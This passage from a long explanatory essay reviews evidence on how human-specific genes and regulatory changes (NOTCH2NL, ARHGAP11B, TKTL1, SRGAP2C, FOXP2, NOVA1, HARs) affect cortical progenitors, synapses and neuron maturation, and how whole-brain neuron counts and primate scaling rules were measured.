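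With both genes active, the number of basal progenitors rose while the number of radial glia stayed about the same. Eşiyok and colleagues argue that neither gene alone could have enlarged the cortex, because *NBPF14* would have used up the radial glia and *NOTCH2NLB* would have kept them from producing enough basal progenitors.

A simple model supports the argument about *NBPF14* but not the one about *NOTCH2NLB*. Suppose there are *R* radial glia, each divides once per round, and half of the daughters leave the pool. The pool stays at *R*, and *R* cells leave in every round. If 60 percent leave instead, 1.2*R* cells leave in the first round, but the pool shrinks by a fifth each round, and by the third round fewer cells have left in total than if half had left each time. If 40 percent leave, only 0.8*R* cells leave in the first round, but the pool grows by a fifth each round, and by the fourth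 round the total is higher than if half had left each time. *NOTCH2NLB* alone could therefore have increased the number of neurons if neuron production lasted long enough. The experiments ran for two days in mice and eight in organoids and measured progenitors, so they don't show what would have happened by birth.

The pair of genes raised the share of basal radial glia in mouse tissue but not in chimpanzee organoids, where *NOTCH2NLB* had a stronger effect on whether cells stayed at the ventricle. The organoid result probably deserves more weight, because chimpanzee cells are much closer than mouse cells to those of the ancestor in which these genes arose.

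Some people are missing part of 1q21 on one chromosome, and others have an extra copy of that part. According to Lancaster, 72 percent of those with a deletion have an abnormally small head, and 42 percent of those with a duplication have an abnormally large one. This is rare evidence from living people, and both effects are in the expected direction.

The link between 1q21 and brain size does not show which gene is responsible, because the region contains many. A gene whose loss shrinks the brain also may not have enlarged it during evolution. For example, Lancaster describes organoids with a mutation in *CDK5RAP2*, a gene that other mammals also have. These organoids were smaller than normal by about as much as a chimpanzee's brain is smaller than a human's. Eşiyok and colleagues suggest growing organoids from people with the 1q21 deletion and adding back *NOTCH2NLB* and *NBPF14*, separately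 and together, which would help to separate the effects of these two genes from those of their neighbours. People with 1q21 deletions or duplications can also have autism and schizophrenia, so these changes affect more than brain size.

### ARHGAP11B and the upper layers

*ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of *ARHGAP11A* that arose after the human line split from the chimpanzee line. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, the gene gained its effect on progenitors after the duplication, when a C changed to a G. Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the gene.

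Lancaster reviews tests in three systems:

- **Mice:** Adding the gene to the developing cortex produced more basal progenitors and, in places, folds like those of a human brain.
- **Marmosets:** These small monkeys have a nearly smooth cortex. When researchers used a virus to insert *ARHGAP11B*, the brain became slightly larger and the cortex thicker, with a new fold.
- **Chimpanzee organoids:** The gene increased the number of basal progenitors here too, so the effect does not depend on the peculiarities of mice or monkeys.

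In the marmoset experiment, *ARHGAP11B* enlarged the brain of a living primate, but it increased the number of neurons only in the upper layers, as one would expect from a gene that acts on basal progenitors. If the gene had the same effect in human evolution, humans should have thicker upper layers than chimpanzees and other apes, but anatomists find no such difference.

Lancaster considers the role of *ARHGAP11B* in the growth of the human brain unclear. The gene might have kept the upper layers from thinning as the cortex widened, but this is speculation. The experiments show that it can enlarge a cortex, but not whether it enlarged ours in the same way.

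### Changes in the control of shared genes

Humans can also have more progenitors because an old gene is more active. *FZD8* makes a receptor for Wnt, a signal that affects how progenitors divide, and one of the HARs lies in a regulatory element near this gene. Lancaster reports that, in mouse embryos, the human version of this element was more active than the chimpanzee version. Researchers then made mice in which the human element controlled an added *FZD8* gene. Progenitors in these mice divided more, and the cortex was slightly larger.

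Few HARs have such complete evidence linking a changed sequence to a changed brain. But the mice made more of the receptor than usual, so the size of the effect does not show how much the human mutations contributed. Measuring that would require changing only those DNA letters at the element's normal place in the genome.

Another HAR lies near *PPP1R17*, a gene that is active in the basal progenitors of primates but not of mice. When researchers raised its activity in mouse cells, the cells took longer to divide. Primate progenitors also divide more slowly than those of mice, and *PPP1R17* may help explain this difference. Its role in the difference between humans and apes is still uncertain.

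Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, looked for such changes across the genome. They isolated basal radial glia from human, chimpanzee and gorilla organoids and checked which stretches of DNA were unpacked enough for transcription factors to reach. They found 599 possible regulatory elements that were more accessible in human cells and linked them to 589 genes. In a separate comparison, 939 genes differed in activity between human and chimpanzee basal radial glia.

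Many of the genes that were more active in humans affect cell shape, including the long fibres of basal radial glia. Cells with more complex fibres tend to divide more in species with a large cortex. The team altered two such genes, *FAM107A* and *CNGA3*, in human organoids and found that both contribute to the cells' complex shape.

Schütze and colleagues think that many of the differences among the great apes come from how they control the genes they share. Their results make it less likely that a handful of new genes explains everything about human progenitors. But the 599 accessible elements don't imply 599 mutations, since one altered transcription factor can make many stretches of DNA accessible even if their sequence is the same in every ape. HARs were about twice as common among the 599 as expected, though this was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p*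 = 0.051).

### The dispute over TKTL1

*What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* points out that most of the known human changes in progenitors were probably also present in Neanderthals and Denisovans, because those groups had the same genetic changes. *TKTL1* is an exception, because its protein in nearly all living people differs by one amino acid from the Neanderthal version. Like other changes since the split from the Neanderthals, this one came too late to explain most of the growth in brain size, but it might explain a later change within the brain.

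Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the modern and archaic versions in animals, organoids and brain tissue. The modern version led to more basal radial glia and more neurons, and the team suggested that it helped expand the frontal lobe. If so, people who still have the archaic version should have noticeably less frontal cortex. Other researchers replied that gnomAD, a public database of human genomes, includes such people.

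In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) looked for people with the archaic version of *TKTL1* among about 450,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found 62. Sixteen were men, who make no modern version of the protein because the gene is on the X chromosome and men have only one. Of the 46 women, one had two archaic copies and 45 had one copy of each version.

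In brain scans of five unrelated carriers of the archaic version, the area and thickness of the frontal cortex lay mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 matched people without it. The team also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of 600 matched people. Many carriers had degrees, including four of the nine men.

Five scans could easily miss a difference of a few percent. Most carriers are women who also have one modern copy, which might be enough for normal development. Still, the laboratory results implied a large effect, and these people show no sign of one. *TKTL1* may affect progenitors in a dish but make little difference to an adult brain, perhaps because later development compensates.

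Changes labelled "fixed" sometimes turn out not to be. In the same study, Molz and colleagues checked 37 protein changes that a catalogue had listed as present in every living human. For 17 of them, at least one person in UK Biobank had the archaic version.

### Whether these genes made the human brain large

Most experiments with duplicated genes reproduce the evolutionary change poorly. Researchers usually insert several copies of a gene and make them highly active, often at a stage of development they choose. In evolution, the duplication added one copy at a particular place on a chromosome, where nearby regulatory elements controlled it. Lancaster therefore recommends making only the human change, at the matching place in the genome of a closely related species. A much smaller effect in such a test would mean that the earlier results came largely from the high dose of the gene.

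Some genes that humans share with other apes also give positive results in these tests. Lancaster mentions *TMEM14B*, which arose in primates, and *TBC1D3* and *CROCCP2*, which arose in apes. All three increase basal radial glia when researchers add them to the mouse cortex, yet chimpanzees have these genes without having human-sized brains. A positive result in mice shows that a gene can promote growth, but connecting the gene with the growth that happened only in humans requires other evidence.

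One might also expect people who lack a gene essential to the human brain to be severely affected or not to survive. Lancaster searched gnomAD, which then had 76,215 genomes from people without severe disease, for people in whom both copies of a human-specific gene were broken. She also included two duplicates of *SRGAP2*, a gene that affects how synapses mature.

| Gene | People with no working copy | Similar gene that might replace it |
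|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH2NLA* | None | *NOTCH2NLB*, *NOTCH2NLC* |
| *NOTCH2NLB* | Several | *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLC* |
| *NOTCH2NLC* | Several | *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* |
| *SRGAP2B* | Several | *SRGAP2C* |
| *SRGAP2C* | Several | *SRGAP2B* |
| *ARHGAP11B* | Several | No close copy known to have the same effect |

Lancaster takes the absence of anyone without *NOTCH2NLA* as support for its necessity, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. If a fraction *f* of all copies of a gene are broken and people pair up at random, about *f*² of people have two broken copies. Among 76,215 people, the expected number with two broken copies is 76,215 × *f*², which reaches one only when *f* is about 0.36 percent, or one copy in 276. A dispensable gene could have fewer broken copies than that.

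Another difficulty is that most large databases rely on short pieces of DNA, which software can assign to the wrong gene when two genes are almost identical. Real and colleagues avoided this by using long, continuous sequences. They examined 69 single sets of human chromosomes (each person has two) and found *NOTCH2NLA* in all of them. With a sample this small, the gene could still be missing from up to about 4 percent of sets in the wider population, but this is better evidence that it matters.

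For *NOTCH2NLB*, redundancy is a convincing answer. Only 46 of the 69 sets contained it. In the other 23, gene conversion had turned it into another copy of *NOTCH2NLA*. If those proportions are typical, about one person in nine has extra *NOTCH2NLA* instead of *NOTCH2NLB*. Since the two proteins are nearly the same, these people have not lost much. Their lack of *NOTCH2NLB* also means that its pairing with *NBPF14* cannot be essential, although *NOTCH2NLA* may work with *NBPF14* just as well.

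*NOTCH2NLC* was missing from four sets, but all four had *NOTCH2NLA*, which could plausibly have made up for the loss there too. The total amount of NOTCH2NL protein is probably what matters, so someone who lacked all three genes would be a much better test of whether humans need the protein.

The case of *SRGAP2* is less clear. Both of its duplicates make a working protein, so one might make up for the loss of the other. But the reported counts are for each gene separately, so they do not show whether anyone lacks both. Real and colleagues also describe *SRGAP2C* as the least variable copy in its family, which suggests that *SRGAP2B* may not be a full substitute.

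Redundancy in this sense does not apply to *ARHGAP11B*, because its closest relative, *ARHGAP11A*, lacks the one-letter change that gave the duplicate its effect. Unrelated genes that also multiply basal progenitors, such as *NBPF14*, might compensate for its loss. It is also possible that people without the gene have slightly fewer neurons than they would have had with it. The database does not record brain size, and healthy brains vary so much in size that nobody would notice a difference of a few percent. If the database entries are correct, people can grow up without *ARHGAP11B* and not have severe disease, so the human brain does not seem to depend on the gene, although the gene may have helped to enlarge it.

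## Genes that alter how neurons mature and connect

Some human genetic changes act while neurons grow branches and connect with one another, and seem to have little effect on how many neurons form. Most research on these changes concerns pyramidal neurons, which make up 70 to 90 percent of the neurons in the cortex, according to *Prefrontal cortex pyramidal cell morphology*, a summary from CARTA, an American research centre on human origins. Their dendrites carry tiny swellings called spines. Most of the synapses that excite a pyramidal neuron are on these spines, so researchers often count spines to estimate the number of synapses.

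A change at this stage could alter a quantitative parameter, such as the number of synapses per neuron or the length of time in which experience shapes them. It could also alter the learning rule, which determines how a synapse changes when the neurons on either side of it are active. Suppose one neuron fires and a second fires a short time Δ*t* later. In a common simplified model, the synapse between them then strengthens by

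Δ*w* = *A* × *e*^(−Δ*t*/*τ*)

Here *A* is the largest possible change, and *τ* sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. Raising *A* or *τ* changes only a number in the rule. If the same sequence of firing weakened the synapse instead, the rule itself would be different, and the human brain would have the kind of new architecture that would contradict the argument.

### SRGAP2C and the number of synapses

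*SRGAP2C* is a shortened copy of *SRGAP2A*, a gene found in all mammals. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* dates the copy to about 2.4 million years ago. Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues (2019), in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*, explain that the SRGAP2A protein limits the number of synapses on a neuron and helps them mature. SRGAP2A proteins work in pairs. The SRGAP2C protein has most of the part that forms pairs but lacks the rest, so when it joins an SRGAP2A protein, the pair does not work and the cell breaks it down. With less SRGAP2A, a neuron has more synapses, both excitatory and inhibitory, and they take longer to mature.

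*Molecular mechanisms of synaptogenesis* reports that young mice without *Srgap2*, the mouse version of the parent gene, also have more spines, as expected if *SRGAP2C* works by blocking the parent protein. The other working duplicate, *SRGAP2B*, blocks the parent protein too, but *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that it is less active in the human brain and less able to keep the number of spines high.

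In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported on mice they had bred to make SRGAP2C in their cortical pyramidal neurons. They traced the connections to neurons in the upper layers and found that the extra excitatory synapses came from other neurons in the cortex, some nearby and some in distant areas. The mice also learned to tell sensations apart better than ordinary mice did. This is one of the few cases in which a human gene has improved an animal's learning, though only on one type of task.

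Macaques given *SRGAP2C* had brains and synapses that matured more slowly. In 2024, Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues reduced the activity of both duplicates in human neurons and transplanted the neurons into mice. The neurons' synapses matured much faster than usual. This experiment, like the removal of *NOTCH2NL* genes from organoids, started from the normal human level of the protein.

The same experiment linked the duplicates to *SYNGAP1*, a gene that slows the assembly of synapses. When there is less SRGAP2A, more SYNGAP1 protein builds up at the synapse. Human neurons with too little SYNGAP1 become active too early, and people with one faulty copy of the gene can have autism and intellectual disability. Normal human brain development therefore seems to depend on neurons maturing slowly.

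*SRGAP2C* alters how many synapses a neuron has and how long they take to mature, which look like changes in quantity. In the mouse brain, the gene added connections and raised the share that came from the cortex, so it changed the proportions of the wiring as well as the amount.

### HARs in neurons

Some HARs affect how neurons grow. In 2025, Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues studied HARs in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells. According to Gadye's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, a news article from the team's university, chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two neurites, the outgrowths that later become axons and dendrites, while human neurons grew more. When the researchers put human HARs into chimpanzee neurons, those neurons also grew extra neurites.

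Gadye's account makes the result sound broader than it was. *So Fragile, So Human* reports that the team first switched off HARs and the matching chimpanzee sequences to find out which genes they regulate. The team then used prime editing, which can rewrite single DNA letters. One change, in HAR26, raised the activity of the gene *SOCS2* and made human neurons grow more neurites. So the evidence that a particular DNA letter affects neuron growth comes from one HAR. Gadye also calls HARs a big portion of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, but they contain less than a thousandth of the single-letter changes in the human lineage.

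Neurites in a dish are an early stage of growth, so a young neuron with several of them may not become an adult neuron with more branches. The surrounding tissue and the signals a neuron receives also shape its dendrites. Still, unlike a reporter assay, the experiment links the genetic change to how a neuron grows.

Another HAR lies near *CUX1*, which makes a transcription factor active in the upper layers. Lancaster describes how researchers found a mutation in this HAR in people with autism. The mutation made the regulatory element more active, and neurons with more *CUX1* activity had more spines and more stable synapses, so the element can influence how neurons connect. But the mutation occurs in some living people and is not one of the changes that separate humans from chimpanzees, so researchers still need to test what those changes did. Its link to autism also suggests that extra spines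 do not always help.

Most of what is known about HARs comes from mice, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. That study linked another HAR to cognitive flexibility, the ability to drop a learned response when it stops working. That HAR is much older than humans, so its importance for flexible behaviour doesn't show that the human changes in it improved anything.

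No one knows how many genetic changes affect synapses. In *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti (2026) searched 856 human-specific variants and found 36 in genes with an established link to spines. For some of these, the evidence concerns only the ancestral gene, so the human change may have no effect on spines. The team may also have missed relevant variants, because they used an AI assistant for the first round of sorting and most of the human versions have never been tested.

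### Slow maturation

In *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells*, Marchetto, Hrvoj-Mihic and colleagues (2019) compared how human and chimpanzee neurons mature in the same mice. They grew progenitors from two human and two chimpanzee cell lines, labelled each species with a different fluorescent colour, and injected a mixture of the two into the cortex of mice less than a week old. They measured the neurons at six ages over the next 19 weeks.

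The chimpanzee neurons' dendrites had lengthened by the second week and changed little after that. The human neurons' dendrites started to lengthen at about four weeks and were still growing when the experiment ended. By then, their total length and the segments between their branching points were significantly longer than in the chimpanzee neurons. Since both kinds of neuron grew in the same surroundings, the difference in pace must come largely from the cells themselves.

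Lancaster describes the human neurons as having a more complex final shape. The measurements support greater length more clearly than greater branching, because the number of dendritic segments did not differ significantly between the species. Human neurons had significantly more spines at eight weeks, but not at 19. Neither species' neurons had reached their final shape by 19 weeks, which in human development is roughly the time from a pyramidal neuron's first appearance to birth. *Functional maturation of human iPSC-derived pyramidal neurons in vivo*, a separate transplant study, found no spines on human neurons after one month and only about one per eight micrometres of dendrite after six months, so both experiments cover an early part of maturation.

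The cells' electrical activity followed a similar course. In dishes, chimpanzee and bonobo neurons fired more than human neurons after about a week and a half, but less after five or six weeks. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans* also found that human neurons developed more slowly than ape neurons.

Synapse density peaks much later in humans than in macaques, and most of this delay appeared before humans and chimpanzees split. The macaque peak comes at about three months of age. Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2013), in *Synaptogenesis and development of pyramidal neuron dendritic morphology in the chimpanzee neocortex*, found that the chimpanzee peak comes between three and five years. The human line extended the period further, with a peak in mid-childhood. Schmidt and Polleux (2022), in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution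 of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, report that humans continue to remove surplus synapses into their twenties.

Nobody has identified all the causes of the delay. Lancaster describes two possible causes besides the *SRGAP2* duplicates. Neurons change how they produce energy as they mature, and human neurons make this change later than mouse neurons. Certain proteins also keep genes needed for maturation switched off, and this effect weakens only gradually. In experiments, human neurons matured faster when researchers forced the change in energy production or blocked the proteins. But both experiments compared humans with mice, so all apes or all primates may share these mechanisms.

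Lancaster also distinguishes slow maturation from neoteny, a term that biologists often use for slow human development but that originally meant keeping juvenile features in adulthood. Most human neurons eventually mature, and she proposes the word "bradychrony" for this slower schedule. A neuron that matures slowly has longer to add branches and synapses, whereas one that never matured might be no more complex than a young neuron.

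### How much more branched human neurons are

Lancaster reports that human neurons have four times as many spines as chimpanzee neurons. She cites Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2012), who stained neurons from four areas of the chimpanzee cortex and compared them with human ones in *Dendritic Morphology of Pyramidal Neurons in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*. According to the abstract, human dendrites were significantly longer and more branched in every area, but the abstract doesn't mention a fourfold difference in spines.

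A fourfold difference between humans and chimpanzees in synapses per neuron looks high compared with other figures. According to Schmidt and Polleux, human dendrites have up to 40 percent more synapses per unit length than those of chimpanzees, macaques or mice. Even at 40 percent, human dendrites would have to be about 2.9 times as long as chimpanzee dendrites to carry four times as many synapses. The 40 percent figure is uncertain for chimpanzees, since the two studies behind it appear to have compared humans with monkeys and mice. Schmidt and Polleux do mention a three- to fourfold difference in synapses per neuron, but it is between humans and mice.

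The fourfold figure also affects Lancaster's estimate of 14 trillion extra synapses in the human cortex. With 16 billion neurons in humans and 8 billion in other great apes, the estimate works out exactly if a human neuron has 1,000 spines and an ape neuron has 250. Both spine counts are far too low. A pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of a mouse's cortex has about 7,000 excitatory synapses. If neurons in humans and other apes had only that many, the 8 billion extra human neurons alone would add 56 trillion synapses. The 72 megabytes of single-letter changes would then provide one bit for nearly 100,000 extra synapses rather than for 24,000.

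CARTA notes that human neurons were more branched than chimpanzee neurons in all four areas, and that the prefrontal cortex did not stand out. An earlier comparison found 70 percent more spines in the human prefrontal cortex than in the macaque's, but it examined only one human brain.

Much of the increase in synapses may follow from having a larger brain. Schmidt and Polleux cite a count in 25 primate species in which human neurons had the most synapses. But the number of synapses per neuron rises with brain size across these species, and the human number is roughly what one would expect for a primate with a brain our size. If brain size explains the increase, evolution need not have selected for more synapses separately.

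The number of synapses is also a poor way to compare the abilities of distantly related animals. Elston and Manger found that neurons in the visual cortex of some African rodents have more branches and spines than those of primates (*Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched*, 2014). Elephant pyramidal neurons have about the same total dendrite length as human ones, but fewer branches.

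### FOXP2 and the revised story of its selection

*FOXP2*, which makes a transcription factor, became famous because a faulty copy causes severe speech and language difficulties in a large family. The human and chimpanzee proteins differ by two amino acids. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues found that people varied less than expected in the DNA around the gene, as happens when selection quickly spreads a useful change along with the DNA near it. The team estimated that the change had spread within the past 200,000 years, which would have made it a good candidate for explaining the origin of language.

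That account became harder to defend in 2007, when Johannes Krause and colleagues found the same two changes in Neanderthals. If both groups inherited the changes from a common ancestor, the changes are much older than 200,000 years. Selection could still have acted on a different part of the gene, and Lancaster mentions a regulatory element in *FOXP2* where Neanderthals have the older version. But in 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined the gene in hundreds of people from around the world and found no sign of recent selection. The original signal seems to have come from the makeup of the sample, which included only 20 people, few of them of African descent.

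These results remove the evidence for a recent sweep, but the two amino acids could still be important. Selection could have favoured them so long ago that it left no trace in living people. Experiments are needed to determine what the amino acids do.

In 2009, Enard and colleagues put the two human changes into the mouse's own *Foxp2* gene, which avoided the problem of extra copies. The mice were healthy, but they explored less and had less dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. In the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to form habits, neurons had longer dendrites, and their synapses changed more readily. Mice with one broken copy of the gene showed the opposite effects. Pups with the human changes also made different calls, but later studies disagreed about adult calls.

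In 2014, Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues tested how mice with the human version of *FOXP2* learn. A mouse can find food in a maze by remembering the place or by acquiring a habit, such as turning right. Mice with the human version learned faster when both methods were available, but had no advantage when the task required only one. The human changes apparently made it easier to turn deliberate behaviour into habit. This could matter for speech, which requires long sequences of movements made without thinking about each one. But grammar requires much more than this, and the gene's activity also differs in the mouse cortex. Lancaster notes that *FOXP2* is active in layers 3 to 6 in primates and only in layer 6 in other mammals.

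If the human version of *FOXP2* only made synapses in the striatum change by larger amounts, it raised *A* in the model. The mice's behaviour looks less like a simple increase, because they moved more easily from one kind of learning to another but did not learn better in general. A modest change in one structure could produce this by altering the balance between two systems that mice already had, so even *FOXP2* is not a clear case of a new learning rule.

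### NOVA1

After a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts out some pieces and joins the rest. This process, called splicing, lets one gene produce several proteins. The protein NOVA1 controls splicing in neurons, including the splicing of RNA from many genes needed at synapses. Nearly all living people have a version of NOVA1 that differs by one amino acid from the version in Neanderthals, Denisovans and other animals.

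In 2021, Cleber Trujillo and colleagues put the archaic version into human organoids. These organoids were smaller and had a rougher surface, and their synapses had a different mix of proteins. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues replied that the gene editing had probably damaged the cells' DNA in ways the team had missed. Trujillo's team disputed this.

Yoko Tajima and colleagues made the reverse change in 2025 by giving mice the modern human version of NOVA1. It attached to RNA in much the same places as the mouse version, but the splicing of many genes changed, including some related to vocal behaviour. Pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males made more complex courtship calls. Mice do not learn most of their calls the way children learn words, so these results show that the change affects the brain's control of the voice, but not that it affects language.

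*NOVA1* is hard to classify as altering either a quantity or a rule. Splicing changes the proportions of different proteins, which is a change in quantity. But the proteins may also make a synapse behave differently, and the experiments did not establish whether synapses follow a new rule as a result.

### Where a quantity becomes a rule

The best evidence for different learning rules comes from comparisons between humans and rodents. Schmidt and Polleux report that human synapses strengthen over a wider range of intervals between the firing of two neurons than rodent synapses do, which corresponds to a larger *τ*. They also report that one order of firing weakened human synapses but not rodent synapses, which would be a change in the rule itself. However, the ancestors of humans and rodents separated long before there were apes, so chimpanzee synapses may behave exactly as ours do. Testing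 this requires living brain tissue, which surgeons sometimes remove from human patients but researchers cannot ethically take from healthy apes.

The distinction between parameter and rule is also less sharp than the formula suggests, because changing a number can change what a neuron is able to compute. A larger *τ* lets a synapse connect events that would previously have been too far apart. Longer dendrites can also add new operations. According to Schmidt and Polleux, the outer dendrites of some human neurons respond most to moderate input and less to strong input. Such a dendrite can signal that one of two inputs is active but not both, which would otherwise require several neurons. The measurements again come from comparisons with rodents, but they show that an existing type of cell can gain a new function through changes in its proportions and electrical properties.

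Slower maturation can change what a brain learns without changing its learning rule, because the synapses remain adjustable while a child hears speech, handles tools and watches other people. The extra time is a quantitative change, but its value depends on what there is to learn, so a chimpanzee with a longer childhood and nothing more to learn from might gain very little.

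## Counting neurons: the human brain as an enlarged primate brain

The genetic experiments matter to the argument only if the adult human brain is an ape's brain with more neurons. Checking this requires counting the neurons in whole brains of many species by the same method, which nobody had done for humans until 2009. Textbooks gave figures of 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, the cells that support neurons. In 2007, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about these figures. Most thought the matter was settled, but none could name a source (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

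### How to count a dissolved brain

Researchers used to cut brain tissue into thin slices, count the cells in some of them and estimate the total from those counts. This was slow, and the totals were often uncertain because the density of neurons varies so much from place to place. Herculano-Houzel instead destroyed the tissue and kept only the nuclei, the compartments that hold each cell's DNA. Each neuron has only one nucleus, so counting nuclei is the same as counting cells. She recalls in Scientific American that she later learned the anatomist John Zachary Young had counted free nuclei in 1963.

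Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied the method to human brains:

1. They hardened each brain with a form of formaldehyde, so that the nuclei would survive the later steps.
2. They separated the cortex, together with the white matter (bundles of axons) beneath it, from the cerebellum and from the rest of the brain.
3. They ground each part in detergent, which broke up the cells but left the nuclei whole.
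4. They added a dye that makes DNA glow and shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly through it.
5. They counted the nuclei in a tiny, measured volume under a microscope.
6. They treated a sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share carried it.

If *V* is the volume of the liquid, *ρ* the number of nuclei per unit of volume and *f* the share that carry NeuN, the number of neurons is

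*N* = *V* × *ρ* × *f*

For example, a litre with 100 million nuclei per millilitre contains 100 billion nuclei. If 400 out of 500 sampled nuclei carry NeuN, about 80 billion of the total came from neurons.

In a sample of 500 nuclei, chance typically shifts the measured share that come from neurons by about 2 percentage points. This matters most in the cortex, where only about a fifth of the nuclei come from neurons, so a 2-point shift changes the neuron count by almost a tenth. But the team ground each part of the brain in many batches and added up the results, which evens out much of this error. Each brain took four to six weeks to process.

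NeuN is missing from some neurons, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and some cells in the brainstem. Azevedo and colleagues argue that these are too few to affect the total much. A more serious limitation is that grinding destroys all information about where a neuron was and what it connected to, so the method can show that two brains have the same number of cortical neurons, but not that the neurons form the same areas or circuits.

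### The human count and its critics

The four brains came from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had no dementia and had died of causes unrelated to the brain. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons (range 78.8 to 95.4 billion) and had about as many other cells, which ruled out the textbook ratio of ten glia to one neuron. The cortex made up 82 percent of the brain's mass but contained only 16.3 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total. The cerebellum fit 69 billion neurons into a tenth of the mass because most of its neurons are very small.

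Four brains are a small sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated how far the average for all men could plausibly lie from the average of these four. For a sample of *n* brains with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95 percent confidence interval is

*m* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

Here *t* depends on the sample size and is 3.182 for four brains. With a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the interval is 86.1 ± 13 billion, or about 73 to 99 billion.

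Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion neurons. The woman with the most neurons had 72 billion, fewer than any of the four men. Brain size may explain part of the difference, since the women's brains averaged 1,291 grams and the men's 1,509 grams. Goriely notes that adjusting the count in proportion to brain weight would raise the women's average to 78.6 billion, but among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. He also considers age, sex and small differences in how the two groups prepared the tissue, and finds no clear explanation.

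Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure and stresses that human brains are difficult to study after death. He also recommends caution in using such estimates. The 86 billion figure is best treated as approximate, since the counts in the nine brains range from 62 to 95 billion.

The number of cortical neurons matters more to the argument than the total, and it is also uncertain. Azevedo and colleagues list two earlier microscope studies with estimates of 19 to 23 billion and 21 to 26 billion, well above their own 16.3 billion. They also mention differences of more than 50 percent between people of the same sex. In contrast, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports that a microscope count of four Danish brains fell at the low end of the normal range. According to that study,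 the dissolving method is reliable for totals, provided the stain identifies the cells correctly.

### How brain mass grows with the number of neurons

Counts from many species show whether larger brains simply have more neurons or also have larger ones. A neuronal scaling rule describes this relation within a group of animals. It is a power law,

*M* = *a* × *N*^*α*

where *M* is the mass of the brain or of one part, *N* is its number of neurons, and *a* and *α* are constants for that group. If *α* is 1, twice as many neurons make a brain twice as heavy. If *α* is greater than 1, mass grows faster than the number of neurons, so each neuron and the tissue around it take up more space in larger brains. Herculano-Houzel gives these exponents, with humans left out of the primate group:

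| Part of the brain | *α* in rodents | *α* in primates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 1.056 |
| Cortex | 1.744 | 1.077 |
| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 0.990 |
| Remaining areas | 1.153 | 1.013 |

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times (10^1.55) as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. The mass per neuron therefore rises 3.5-fold in rodents but hardly changes in primates.

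SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes an explanation from Jon Kaas, who works with Herculano-Houzel. As a brain grows, its neurons have to reach others that are farther away. Kaas suggests that neurons in most mammals grew longer axons to do this, whereas in primates perhaps 1 percent of neurons grew larger and carried most of the long-distance signals. Comparisons of white matter support this. The agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse and 77 times as much white matter. A capuchin monkey also has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter.

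The wiring of the primate cortex changes somewhat as the number of neurons increases. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that the number of cortical neurons with axons in the white matter rises only as *N*^0.841, where *N* is the total number of cortical neurons. When the total doubles, the number with these long-range connections grows by a factor of about 1.8, so their share falls by about a tenth. This change is gradual and follows the same rule across primates, so it is not evidence of a special human design. But it does make adding neurons harder to distinguish from altering the brain's plan.

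### What the two rules predict for a human brain

One can extend either rule to a brain with 100 billion neurons, the old textbook figure. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, so a rodent brain with 100 billion should weigh

75 g × (100/1.6)^1.55 ≈ 45.6 kg

A capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion neurons. Starting from the capuchin, the primate rule gives

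52 g × (100/3.7)^1.056 ≈ 1.7 kg

Azevedo and colleagues used lines fitted to all the species in each group, which is better than starting from a single animal. They estimated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh over 45 kg, and a primate brain with that many would weigh 1.45 kg. The rodent's body would weigh 109 tons and the primate's 73 kg. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, and the heaviest known brain, a whale's, weighs about 9 kg.

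The doubts about the human count are too small to affect this comparison. According to Herculano-Houzel, a rodent brain of 1.5 kg would have only 12 billion neurons. Even 61 billion, the bottom of the confidence interval for the five women, is about five times as many.

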